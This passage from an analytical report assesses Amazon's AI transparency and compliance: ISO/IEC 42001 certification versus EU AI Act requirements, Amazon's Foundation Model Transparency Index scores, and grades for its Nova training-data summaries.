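The closest equivalent to ISO/IEC 42001 in the Act is the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI. The Commission has chosen a different standard for that system, EN 18286:2026. It announced on 19 October 2026 that the reference to the standard was in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

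A comparison by BSI (2026) shows why ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit for the Act. BSI found nothing in it that matches the Act's requirements on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities, and found that it covers data management only through controls that an organization may leave out. BSI has a commercial interest in the new standard, but it is clear from the text of ISO/IEC 42001 that these controls are optional.

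If a company builds a high-risk system, such as a tool for screening job applicants, on Bedrock and sells it in the EU, it can put AWS's certificate in its supplier file, but it has to meet Article 17 by other means. It has some time to prepare, since the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing (2025, updated October 2026).

### Other certified companies

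AWS claimed only to be the first major cloud provider to be certified. A-LIGN had already certified Synthesia, an AI video company, in September 2024, although ANAB did not accredit A-LIGN until later. In December, the IT services company Cognizant (2024) also announced that it was "first", presumably among companies of its kind.

The certificate has since become much more common. Oracle received one on 5 May 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Oracle and AWS Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Governance* (2026), so having one no longer distinguishes AWS even among large cloud companies. 42Gears, a much smaller software company, announced its own in November in *42Gears Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (IT Business Net, 2026). There are also more accredited certification bodies. BSI (2026) added ANAB accreditation to its existing British and Dutch accreditations in March,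 and described demand for AI audits as growing rapidly.

A buyer comparing two certified suppliers will learn most from the scope of each certificate and the statement of applicability behind it. One supplier's certificate may cover the development of the model on offer, while the other's covers only the service that hosts it.

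## How outside assessors rate Amazon's disclosure

Trade press and AI educators welcomed AWS's first three cards in 2022. VentureBeat called them a "catch up" in a headline, which was fair, since the proposals from Google and IBM were by then three and four years old. A buyer doesn't need to weigh these reactions today, because they concerned only three documents about narrow services and came about a year before Stanford researchers first scored Amazon's disclosure against a fixed list of questions.

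### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

That list belongs to the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which covers companies that build foundation models (large general-purpose models like Nova). For each company's flagship model, the researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company has made public, and each yes earns a point. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions concern what went into the model (data, labor, computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. The standards are specific; for example, a company earns the point for the size of its training data only if it gives a figure for each type of data, such as text or images.

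| Edition | Amazon | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 12 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 41 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 39 | 40.69 | 95 (IBM) |

Amazon's scores are not strictly comparable from year to year. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include new information, and this accounts for much of the general rise in scores that year. For 2025 they rewrote the questions. They also set a higher standard for several of them, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) by CRFM, the Stanford research center behind the index. Amazon's disclosure could therefore have improved even though its score fell by two points.

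Comparing Amazon with other companies in the same year is safer. Amazon ranked last of ten companies in 2023 and sixth of thirteen in 2025, when its score fell far less than Meta's (29 points) or OpenAI's (14 points). This comparison is still rough because the group of companies also changed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that companies selling mainly to other businesses scored well above the rest. It includes Amazon in this group, but the other three members (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78, twice Amazon's score. Amazon ranked in the middle, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one.

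Amazon was one of seven companies that wrote their own reports for 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). It could also revise its answers during the process, so its score of 39 is not the result of researchers overlooking information. In one revision, Amazon got the point for explaining how it had released Nova Premier by describing a private test of four to five weeks with selected customers, after first giving no answer.

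### What the Nova Premier card earned

Amazon's 2025 score is for Nova Premier, which Amazon has since retired. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* explains each scoring decision, so readers can see what the service card contributed to the score.

Amazon got the point for listing the risks it had considered, because the card named five kinds: harmful content, fairness, robustness, privacy and severe "frontier" risks such as help with weapons. It didn't get the next point, which required figures for a majority of the listed risks, because it had published none for fairness, robustness or privacy. For harmful content, the card reported safe responses to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts, and Amazon had published figures on the frontier risks in a separate report.

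The later Nova 2 Lite card does give a fairness figure. With the same list of risks and a similar separate report, that would make three out of five and might well earn the point. But the figure covers only prompts designed to draw out bias. It doesn't show whether the model works equally well for different groups of users, the comparison Mitchell and colleagues wanted from a model card.

Amazon scored worst on disclosing how it built the model, with 6 of 34 points. It declined to name its web crawler or say how much computing power the training took. It named the chips (its own Trainium1 and Nvidia's A100 and H100) but not how many it used. It did earn a point for disclosing that it used its own computers. When the researchers asked how much data it had trained on, it instead gave the length of text that each Nova model can take in at once. It disclosed a licensing deal with the New York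 Times, but the researchers could not tell whether that was the only source of licensed data, so it got no point there either. They also withheld the point for basic properties because Amazon had not disclosed the model's size or fully described its architecture.

Amazon earned one point for naming the outside evaluators it had paid to test the model, including the red-teaming company ActiveFence and the research group METR. It lost a related point because it did not disclose the terms of the evaluations, such as whether an evaluator could publish its results without Amazon's permission. A buyer who sees "independent red teaming" in a card has reason to ask about those terms.

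Some of the index's points have little to do with what a buyer needs. An organization chart counts as much as risk figures. Amazon earned a point for stating that it gives nobody special access to Nova, because the index rewards disclosure whatever the answer is. The total score is a reasonable measure of how open a company is, but a poor guide to how well or safely its model works. Buyers will find the scoring decisions on individual points more useful than the total.

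### The training-data summary for Nova 2 Lite

EU law now covers much of what Amazon declined to tell Stanford about training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. Providers must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, and enforcement started a year later. The summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, such as a novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a dataset that contains her books.

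Companies were slow to comply. By March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The duty already applied when Amazon launched Nova 2 Lite in December 2025, but the model's service card still had no summary in May 2026. The version the lab later graded is dated 27 July, six days before enforcement began.

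The AI Accountability Lab, at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries by a method that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out. The lab goes through the template field by field with up to 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives contact details and whether its links lead anywhere relevant. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, which the researchers chose by judging how much the information matters. The answers produce two percentages:

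- Transparency, which is about whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
- Usefulness, which is about whether people can get at the information and understand it well enough to act on it.

According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* (2026), assessors scoring correctness assume that a statement is accurate unless something in the summary contradicts it. Amazon's correctness score of 89.53% therefore does not reflect a check of the summary against the training data.

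On 4 August 2026 AIAL gave the Nova 2 Lite summary 71.93% for transparency and 62.3% for usefulness. Both scores are a C+, which the lab labels "Adequate" and defines as somewhat transparent and useful, with major limitations. It found that Amazon mostly followed the template but described its data in general terms and did not list the large public datasets it used. The section on public data scored 51.46% for transparency and 44.44% for usefulness. The section on scraped websites was clear enough to read but scored 39.76% for usefulness, the lowest of any section.

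The section on user data had the lowest transparency score, 45.45%, with zero for clarity. This need not worry a company that uses Nova 2 Lite through Bedrock, where AWS does not train on customers' data. But Amazon told Stanford that it uses interactions on its public Nova website to "develop, and improve" its services, including AI models, and Stanford withheld a point because it was unclear whether this meant training. Two groups with different methods found Amazon vague about user data, although they assessed different Nova models.

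Amazon still compares well with its larger competitors. These are some of the grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) as of 2 December 2026:

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias | Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
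| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The Nova 2 Lite summary is nineteenth in the lab's list of 64 graded summaries, and no summary from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft has a higher grade for usefulness. Most of the summaries above it come from small or open-source developers, which probably risk less by naming their sources.

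However, the lab lists Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic among 46 models that, in its preliminary view, need a summary but for which it could not find one. Several of IBM's recent Granite models are also on the list, despite IBM's score of 95 on the Stanford index. European buyers of Nova 2 Sonic have reason to ask AWS where the summary is, particularly since the AI Office is investigating compliance and can impose fines.

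### Which gaps are Amazon's own

Nearly all companies leave out some of the same information as Amazon. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about training data, computing power, and what happens after release. No company adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on some of the answers. On the European summaries, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, though the template calls for them.

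The same goes for harm in actual use. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a study of 13 providers, including Amazon. The study found that more is known than ever about how people use these models, but the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown, so a buyer could not solve this by choosing another supplier. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite card also has no record of incidents.

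The missing risk figures seem more specific to Amazon. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' risks, even if outsiders can't reproduce them, but the Nova 2 Lite card still has no figures for robustness or privacy. Amazon also seems to lag behind other providers in disclosing the public datasets it used. The lab complains that most providers name Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. Amazon's summary doesn't explicitly list such datasets at all.

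Amazon chose a better place than usual for its summary, putting it with the service card, where someone assessing the model would probably look first. The lab had trouble finding many of the summaries, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the model's documentation.

### The cards as transparency tools

The cards' main strengths are that anyone can read them and that they are specific about a product's limits. A law firm, for example, can learn in a few minutes from the Nova 2 Lite card that it should not rely on the model for professional guidance in medicine, law or finance. The common format also makes it easy to compare Amazon's products with each other, though it helps less with other companies' products.

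Amazon also uses the cards as evidence in its 23-page report under the OECD's Hiroshima process, from November 2025, which links to the card for Nova Micro, Lite and Pro. The card gives more detail than the report has room for, but it isn't an independent source, because Amazon wrote both. The report and the Nova 2 Lite card describe Amazon's work with "specialized firms and academics" on red teaming in nearly the same words, so one doesn't corroborate the other.

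Critics can fairly object that AWS chooses which tests to report and keeps the test prompts for Nova 2 Lite private. Some of this secrecy is justified, because published prompts would help attackers and could end up in other models' training data. But AWS could have an outside laboratory run the private tests and publish the result, much as iBeta did for face matching. Amazon also chose to publish prompts for most of Nova Premier's capability benchmarks, but none for its risk evaluations.

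The cards also contain little about how Amazon builds its models. In May 2026 the Nova 2 Lite card covered training data sources in one clause, which mentioned licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available data. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* has a longer list, but it covers AWS's generative services as a whole and states only that Amazon "may" train on each type. The lab criticized other companies for similar wording because readers can't tell from it what a company did with a particular model.

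The usual reply is that AWS writes the cards for customers, and they do read that way. Much of the Nova 2 Lite card is about a company that wants catalog descriptions of products such as trash bags, and how it should judge the results. Such a company doesn't need to know the number of chips or see an organization chart, so the reply is a good answer to many of the points Amazon lost in Stanford's assessment. It is even partly persuasive on copyright. AWS promises uncapped cover if a third party claims that the output of a generally available Nova model infringes its intellectual property, and its standard terms cover claims over the training data. A customer with that protection has less reason to ask what data the model was trained on.

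The reply does not help the novelist, who isn't a customer. It also does not excuse the missing figures on robustness and privacy, which customers need more than anyone else. IBM also sells mainly to businesses and earned 95 points, so a company with business customers can disclose more. Since Amazon published its training-data summary with the card, it can no longer say that the page is only for customers.

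AWS suggests in the Nova 2 Lite card that customers cite it in their own documentation, but that is not evidence that they do. The University of Florida's *AWS Nova 2 Lite* page, part of its catalog of models available to users, lists the training data as "Not Disclosed". Whoever wrote the entry may have done so before Amazon published the training data summary, or may not have known to look for it in a service card.
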